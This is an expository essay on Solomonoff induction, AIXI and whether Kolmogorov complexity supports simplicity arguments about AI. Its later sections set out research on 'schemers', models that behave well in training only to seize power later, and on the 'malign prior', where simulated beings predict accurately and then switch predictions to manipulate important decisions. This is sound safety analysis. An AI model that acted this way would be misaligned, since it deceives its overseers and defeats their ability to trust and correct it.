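In 1978 Solomonoff proved the theorem that justifies the method. Let the data come from a source μ whose probabilities a program can compute, and let K(μ) be the length of the shortest such program. At each step, take the difference between the probability that M gives to the next digit being 0 and the true probability under μ, and square it. The expected total of these squares, over an infinite sequence of predictions, is at most

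(ln 2 / 2) · K(μ), or about 0.35 · K(μ).

The proof is short.

1. M(x) is at least 2^−K(μ) · μ(x) for all data x, because a program for μ is among the ingredients of M. (The usual statement leaves out a constant that depends on the machine.)
2. The quantity log₂(μ(x)/M(x)) is the number of extra bits needed to encode the data using M instead of μ. By step 1, it never exceeds K(μ), however long the data. In natural logarithms, the limit is K(μ) · ln 2.
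3. These extra costs add up from one prediction to the next, and the expected cost of each prediction, in natural logarithms, is at least twice the squared difference between the two probabilities. The squares therefore total at most half of K(μ) · ln 2.

For a source with a 1,000-bit program, the limit is about 347. If M's probabilities were wrong by 0.1 at every step, each prediction would add 0.01 to the total, which would reach the limit after about 34,700 predictions. The errors must therefore shrink towards zero in the long run. Vitanyi gives the example of a sequence that alternates between the binary digits of π and the results of fair coin flips. M becomes almost certain of the digits of π and gives probabilities close to one half for the coin flips.

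The theorem covers every source that a computer could simulate, which is a very large class, and nobody needs to know which source is the right one. But it doesn't limit when the errors occur, so a predictor could do badly on the first few thousand digits and still satisfy the bound. Gács and Vitányi also accept the criticism that M, which no program can compute, is a different kind of thing from the computable sources it predicts. Solomonoff looked for practical approximations for the rest of his life. In the 1990s he started a company to predict share prices with his theories, but dropped it because, he said, "convergence was not fast enough."

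By the invariance theorem, changing the universal machine changes K(μ) by at most a constant. If programs for one machine need a 10,000-bit translator to run on another, the error bound can rise by about 3,466. That increase is large but finite, so it becomes negligible when averaged over a long enough sequence.

### AIXI

A predictor only watches. Marcus Hutter, a German computer scientist, asked what would happen if the same prior guided an agent that acts. At each step the agent chooses an action a and receives an observation o and a reward r, which is a number. AIXI is the agent that chooses its actions by this rule:

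aₖ = arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ_{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−length of q)

Here k is the present step and m the last one. The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

| Part | Meaning | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 2^(−length of q) | The weight of a program q, which represents a possible environment | Solomonoff |
| U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ | Only programs count that, given these actions, return exactly these observations and rewards | Solomonoff's universal machine, extended by Hutter to take actions |
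| rₖ + … + rₘ | The total reward from now until the last step | Hutter, from reinforcement learning |
| Σ over each o and r | An average over everything the environment might do next | Decision theory |
| max over each a | The agent will choose the best action at every later step too | Decision theory |
| arg max | The action that comes out best is the one AIXI takes now | Decision theory |

Hutter created AIXI by combining a standard method of planning with Solomonoff's prior. Kolmogorov contributed little to it directly, since Solomonoff also used program length on a universal machine.

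For example, suppose one step remains and two programs fit the history. The first is 3 bits shorter, so it has eight times the weight of the second. Going left earns 0.1 under the first program and nothing under the second. Going right earns nothing under the first and 1 under the second. Left scores 8 × 0.1 = 0.8 and right scores 1 × 1 = 1. AIXI goes right because the larger reward outweighs the second program's lower probability.

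Shane Legg and Hutter used the same ingredients to define a measure of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ.

V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in the environment μ, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. K(μ) is Kolmogorov's measure in its prefix form, and the weight 2^(−K(μ)) is Solomonoff's. Legg and Hutter contributed the idea of scoring an agent by its average reward over all environments. AIXI gets the highest possible score, more or less by construction, provided that AIXI and the score are defined using the same universal machine.

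### A badly chosen machine

In an early paper on the agent, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Hutter expected that no other universal agent would learn significantly faster. He also noted that the simple guarantees that exist for prediction errors have no equivalent for reward. One reason is that some actions can't be undone. If one of two doors leads to permanent reward and the other to none, and nothing indicates which is which, no agent can do well both in this world and in one where the doors are swapped.

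Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that the problem is more serious, because the choice of universal machine can determine how AIXI behaves. For any computable way of behaving, such as always doing nothing, they construct a universal machine on which a particular environment has a very short program. In this environment everything is normal as long as the agent does nothing, but any other action leads to zero reward forever. An AIXI built on this machine will do nothing as long as the expected reward for doing so stays above a tiny threshold, which the machine's designer can set in advance.

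More data won't correct this mistake. In Solomonoff induction, every new digit tests every program, so a false program with a large weight soon loses that weight. AIXI, however, observes only the results of the actions it takes. Its false belief is about actions it never takes, so everything it observes fits the belief. The invariance theorem still holds for the complexity of each environment, but a constant factor in the prior is enough to determine which actions the agent takes, and therefore what it can learn.

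An AIXI built on one machine can therefore have almost the lowest possible Legg–Hutter score when a different machine defines the score. Leike and Hutter also examined a weaker standard, Pareto optimality, which requires only that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. They proved that every agent meets this standard when all computable environments are included, because for each way of behaving, some environment rewards it and punishes the alternatives.

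One could answer, as Kolmogorov did about his own constant, that a reasonable machine would not contain such a trap. That answer is plausible for the machine in the proof, which Leike and Hutter designed to cause trouble, but it makes AIXI's merits depend on a judgement about which machines are reasonable, and the theory doesn't supply one. Making the agent explore would expose a false belief in a trap, but a single experiment would be fatal if the trap were real.

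### Agents inside the world, and the gap to practice

AIXI is also separate from the world it acts on. The program q receives actions and returns observations, but it doesn't include the computation that chooses the actions. This causes a problem when two AIXI agents interact. Each considers only computable environments, and an environment that contains another AIXI isn't computable, so neither agent's hypotheses include its actual environment.

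Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, including Hutter, extended the theory to agents that are part of their world in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). These agents start from a Solomonoff prior and predict their own actions as well as their observations, so they have to learn about themselves too. Such an agent can consider that others may run a similar algorithm. Its own choice is then evidence about what they will choose, which allows some forms of cooperation that agents separate from their environment cannot reach. Meulemans and colleagues also show that these agents can form consistent predictions of one another. The agents remain ideals because the prior is uncomputable.

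Google DeepMind's report *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses AIXI as an upper limit on intelligence and acknowledges the gap between it and practical systems. Leike and Hutter's results imply that this limit depends on the choice of universal machine. AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI that Hutter describes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007), shows how large the gap is. It considers only programs of up to l bits that take at most t steps per action, and it needs on the order of t · 2^l steps to choose each action. With l = 100, which is far too short for a program that describes anything like the real world, it already needs about 10^30 · t steps.

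## Do simplicity arguments about AI follow from Kolmogorov's theory?

Simplicity arguments about AI mostly don't follow from Kolmogorov's theory. Neither his definition nor the invariance theorem determines which objects occur in the world or which ones a learning method will find. Such arguments need a premise about one or the other, and that premise has to come from somewhere else.

### A simpler goal for a deceptive model

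A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Training changes them in small steps to improve the network's score. Some AI safety researchers worry that training could produce a "schemer", a model that behaves well in training only because this will help it gain power later. Evan Hubinger argued in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, that simplicity favours such models, and Joe Carlsmith examined the argument in *Scheming AIs* (2023).

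Hubinger's measure of simplicity is the length of the program we would get by rewriting the network's algorithm in a language such as Python, which is close to Kolmogorov complexity. He treats this length as a sum:

complexity of the model = world model + optimisation procedure + goal.

The world model stores the network's information about the world, and the optimisation procedure searches for ways to reach the goal. Hubinger assumes that these two parts are the same in an honest model and a schemer, so any difference in simplicity comes from the goal. An honest model needs the particular goal its developers intended, which may be complicated. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, since many such goals give it a reason to behave well for now. If training favours short algorithms, it can select a schemer with the simplest of these goals.

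Carlsmith doubts that the parts separate so neatly. A schemer also has to work out when to behave and when to stop, which may take extra parameters. Even if the sum is right, the saving in parameters looks small. If at most 1 per cent of a trillion-parameter model represents 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes up at most about a million parameters, or a millionth of the model.

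A schemer wouldn't save even that much, because it needs the concept of honesty to pass as honest. It can save only on the bits used to point to one concept in its world model instead of another. Carlsmith imagines a model with 2^50 concepts (about a million billion), so a 50-bit label is enough to identify each one. If one parameter stores one bit and the simplest honest goal has a label of about average length, the schemer saves at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

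Kolmogorov expected reasonable programming methods to differ by hundreds of bits. Carlsmith doesn't compare the saving in parameters with this figure, and parameters and program bits are different units. But if they are roughly comparable, switching from one reasonable language to another could outweigh the whole saving and make the honest model the simpler one. Carlsmith says he can't tell when such constants matter, so he prefers to count parameters directly.

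Saving a tiny share of the model's capacity could still have a large effect on probability. Under the universal prior, an advantage of 50 bits would make the schemer about 10^15 times as likely. The saving is negligible only if simplicity matters for the reason Carlsmith finds most convincing, which is that a simpler algorithm frees parameters for raising the score in other ways. The argument therefore depends on how strongly training favours shorter algorithms, which theorems about K don't establish.

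Carlsmith also points out that if training selected very strongly for simple goals, it should, oddly, produce a schemer with the simplest long-term goal. That goal might be to maximise the amount of hydrogen, even if the training tasks were all about collecting gold coins. He is sceptical of this, partly because he doubts that we can ignore the path training takes to reach a model.

### Counting goals and counting programs

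A related argument, which needs no measure of simplicity, is that many more goals lead to scheming than to honest good behaviour, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalise. Their example is a network that learns to add numbers of up to four digits from 992 problems. About 10^430,096,561 functions give the right answers to those problems, and nearly all of them fail on the other 99,999,008, yet networks do learn to add numbers they haven't seen.

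Belrose and Pope make a similar case against the simplicity argument. A network that has only memorised the addition problems it was trained on can do something very simple with all the others, such as always answering 0. By the simplicity argument, training should then favour memorising over learning to add, which again is false. They reject both kinds of argument and put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent.

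Kolmogorov complexity doesn't support the second parody. A program that adds correctly on the 992 training problems and answers 0 to everything else has to identify those problems. If someone chose them at random, that takes about 18,000 bits. A program that always adds doesn't have to identify them, so it is far shorter.

Hubinger replied similarly to the first parody, objecting that one should count programs and that a simple function has a huge number of them, because one can pad its shortest program with comments or useless instructions. Among long programs that fit the data, programs that actually perform addition therefore far outnumber those that memorise. Hubinger conceded that he had no airtight proof that deception is likely in neural networks, and said he had used Kolmogorov complexity because it is a simple framework to reason about. One of the essay's two authors answered that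 there was no reason to expect reasoning about Turing machines to carry over to neural networks.

Hubinger's objection refutes the parody but doesn't restore the original argument. Once we weight programs by length, we can't draw a conclusion from the number of bad goals alone. We would also need to know how long a program each goal requires and how closely training follows these weights. Carlsmith's estimate shows how uncertain even the program lengths are.

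*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with Bertrand's paradox, an old geometry puzzle. If you draw a random chord in a circle, how likely is it to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle?

| How we pick the chord | Probability |
|---|---|
| Join two random points on the circle | 1/3 |
| Pick a random point on a radius and draw the chord at right angles to it | 1/2 |
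| Pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle | 1/4 |

The share of dangerous goals likewise depends on how we list the goals. A critic replied that friendly goals would make up a tiny share of almost any list, unless somebody built very specific information into it. The post's author answered that, of all the DNA sequences that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, yet natural selection readily produces legs. The author still accepts that counting provides some evidence, though less the further the count is from the way training works. That seems right, since the universal prior would fix one way of counting, up to a constant factor, but only for a process that picks programs by tossing coins.

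### Reasoners inside short programs

In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior is "malign", because some of its short programs contain intelligent beings with a motive to distort the prior's predictions. Xu (2020) sets out the argument at length in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*.

1. The weight of a program depends only on its length, so a short program can simulate an entire universe without any penalty for the time this takes.
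2. In some of these universes, intelligent beings evolve. One candidate is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. Xu guesses that the rule, a suitable starting pattern and an instruction for reading off a cell would take about 16 bytes, and allows a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes for such universes in general.
3. The beings work out that people in other universes use the universal prior, and that whatever they write in the right cell will count there as a prediction.
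4. They simulate those people's world and predict it correctly, which preserves their program's weight.
5. When an important decision comes up, they switch to a prediction that serves their own ends.

Sixteen bytes is small compared with the data. Xu estimates that anyone using the prior for an important decision would have at least a megabyte of observations, so every program that still fits them must be about that long. The beings can also concentrate on the cases they care about. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a suitable version of the prior, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Ignoring the other cases gives the beings an advantage equivalent to 30 to 40 bits of program length.

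Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly and then switches need not be longer than one that never switches, because the switch follows from the beings' own reasoning and needs no extra code. Xu also argues that beings with different aims may not cancel each other out, because a program's weight falls so steeply with its length that a single simple universe could have most of the influence over any given decision.

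David Matolcsi argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that the concern about malignity depends little on Solomonoff's prior. He imagines an honest, superintelligent oracle predicting whether people will later approve of going to war with their alien neighbours or of giving in to them. By any normal calculation, war comes out better. But the oracle then reasons that it is probably inside a simulation, in which case the outcome depends on whoever runs the simulation. Any predictor that takes this possibility seriously can be manipulated in the same way, whether or not it measures program length.

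Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, explains why he now takes the argument more seriously. He used to think that if the universal prior gives real weight to our being in a simulation, then we should too, and that this would not be an attack. He changed his mind because Solomonoff induction does not assume that a computer is running it. Under the prior, its data could just as well come from the inside of a star or a random dust cloud. A program that simulates our universe therefore needs extra bits to specify that the data come from a sensor attached to a robot or a brain. Beings who care only about decision-makers would look in such places anyway, so the hypothesis that they exist does not need most of those bits.

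Wyeth says the argument then depends on whether those saved bits outnumber the bits needed to describe the beings' universe, and he thinks either is possible. The beings' universe must also be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have a lot of computing power, and its inhabitants must care about influencing other universes. Their program also loses weight as time passes without any sign of interference. Wyeth guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

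Only the lack of a penalty for computing time comes from Kolmogorov's definition. The other steps are guesses about what beings evolve in simple universes and what those beings would want. A commenter on Wyeth's post points out that a time limit would usually exclude even our own universe as a hypothesis, because simulating it takes so much computation. The same commenter warns that a search over programs might still settle on a predictor with goals of its own. This concern is close to the worry about schemers and doesn't depend on beings from other universes.

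### Simplicity bias in neural networks

Large neural networks can memorise random data, yet they usually find patterns that hold for new data. One explanation is that they have a simplicity bias much like the universal prior's. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, discusses an experiment that Mingard and colleagues published in 2025 as *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. They studied networks that compute Boolean functions, which turn a row of zeros and ones into a single 0 or 1. They gave the networks random weights, without any training, and looked at how often each function f came up. Its probability roughly followed

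2^(−K̃(f)),

where K̃ is a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity based on Lempel–Ziv compression, a method that exploits repeated pieces of text. The result hardly depended on how they drew the random weights, and other measures of complexity gave similar results. But K̃ can be very different from K. A function whose table of outputs spells out the binary digits of π has a short program, but Lempel–Ziv compression would find almost nothing to shorten in it.

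Algorithmic information theory does predict half of this result. Let P(f) be the probability of drawing the function f by some random procedure, and let K(P) be the length of a program for these probabilities. The universal prior gives f at least 2^(−K(P)) times as much weight as P does, and that weight is about 2^(−K(f)). It follows that

P(f) ≤ 2^(K(P) − K(f)), up to a constant factor.

Complex functions must therefore be rare whenever the procedure has a short description. But the bound doesn't imply that every simple function is common, and it can be too loose to be useful. For example, a Boolean function with seven inputs has a table of only 128 digits, and a program that simulates the random networks could easily be longer than that.

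Two recent papers connect neural networks with K itself. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) considers the total number of bits needed to describe a model and then encode the data with its help. It proves that for Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, the description length of the weights can be measured so that the smallest total is, up to a constant, as small as any other method could achieve as the networks' time and memory grow. The proof builds a universal machine out of a Transformer's weights and stores the program in an extra stretch of input.

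They also tested whether training finds such solutions. On an algorithmic task, a network they had built by hand scored well on their measure and generalised well, but standard training methods, starting from random weights, failed to find a comparable one. A solution's good score therefore doesn't ensure that training will find it.

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, starts from weight decay, a common technique that pushes weights towards zero during training. Express all the weights in units of the smallest nonzero weight the network allows, and add up their squares. For a function f, Musat proves that the smallest possible total is approximately

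K(f) / log₂ K(f),

with a relative error that vanishes as K(f) grows. For a program of a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000.

For one direction of the proof, a network with N nonzero weights can be described by listing their positions, which takes about log₂ N bits for each. For the other, the choice of which weights are nonzero can store a program, which the rest of the network can run. The theorem requires fixed-precision weights and a network that can apply the same layer repeatedly with a growing memory. It concerns the best possible network, which training may not find.

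Musat shows why the result doesn't extend easily to random networks. If we draw the weights independently in increasingly wide networks of this kind, either almost none of the networks have small weights overall, or almost all of them never produce any output. The evidence for a simplicity bias in random networks therefore comes from simpler networks and a stand-in for K. The theorem that uses K itself is about minimum weights in a different kind of network, so the two results don't together explain why trained networks generalise.

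### Does the theory justify Occam's razor?

Sterkenburg denies that Solomonoff's theory justifies Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer simpler hypotheses. He also denies that the bias Mingard and colleagues found is a proxy for "the" universal prior. Any method of prediction corresponds to some way of measuring description length, so every method favours what is simple by some measure. For any computable method, we can choose a universal machine and a set of limits that make it count as an approximation to Solomonoff induction, so we learn very little about a neural network by calling it one.

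Occam's razor also plays a smaller part in Solomonoff's theorem than it seems to. The proof only requires the prior to give every computable source some positive weight. Sterkenburg notes that the same family of priors can be defined without mentioning program length, by mixing the hypotheses in Levin's wider class using any computable set of positive weights.

The razor has a partial defense. The weights of infinitely many hypotheses can't add up to more than 1, so all but a few must be tiny, and no computable weighting can exceed 2^(−K) by more than a constant factor. Short programs are therefore the hypotheses for which a prior can guarantee small errors. But this guarantee is useful only if a short program produced the data, and mathematics can't establish that.

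Sterkenburg also adapts an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam to show that no computable predictor, and therefore no real network, can learn every computable pattern. For any computable method of predicting binary digits, a program can run the method and always output a digit to which the method gives a probability of at most one half. The resulting sequence is computable, but the method never does better than guessing on it.

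Defenders of Solomonoff induction usually say that its uncomputability doesn't matter because we can approximate it, and that the choice of machine doesn't matter because different versions of the prior come to agree as data accumulate. The philosopher Sven Neth argued in 2022 that they can't rely on both answers. The convergence holds for the full, uncomputable priors, but computable approximations based on different machines may never agree, however much data they receive. Neural networks are computable, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them. Sterkenburg advises finding out what assumptions a particular network builds in and which kinds of data they suit.

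Musat mentions a proposal by Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) that might remedy the dependence on the choice of machine by measuring program length relative to all the information already available. In Kolmogorov's terms, this is the conditional complexity K(y|x), where x is that information. If x includes translators between the programming languages in use, switching languages should change the measured length very little. Experiments still need to test whether training favours functions that are short by this measure.
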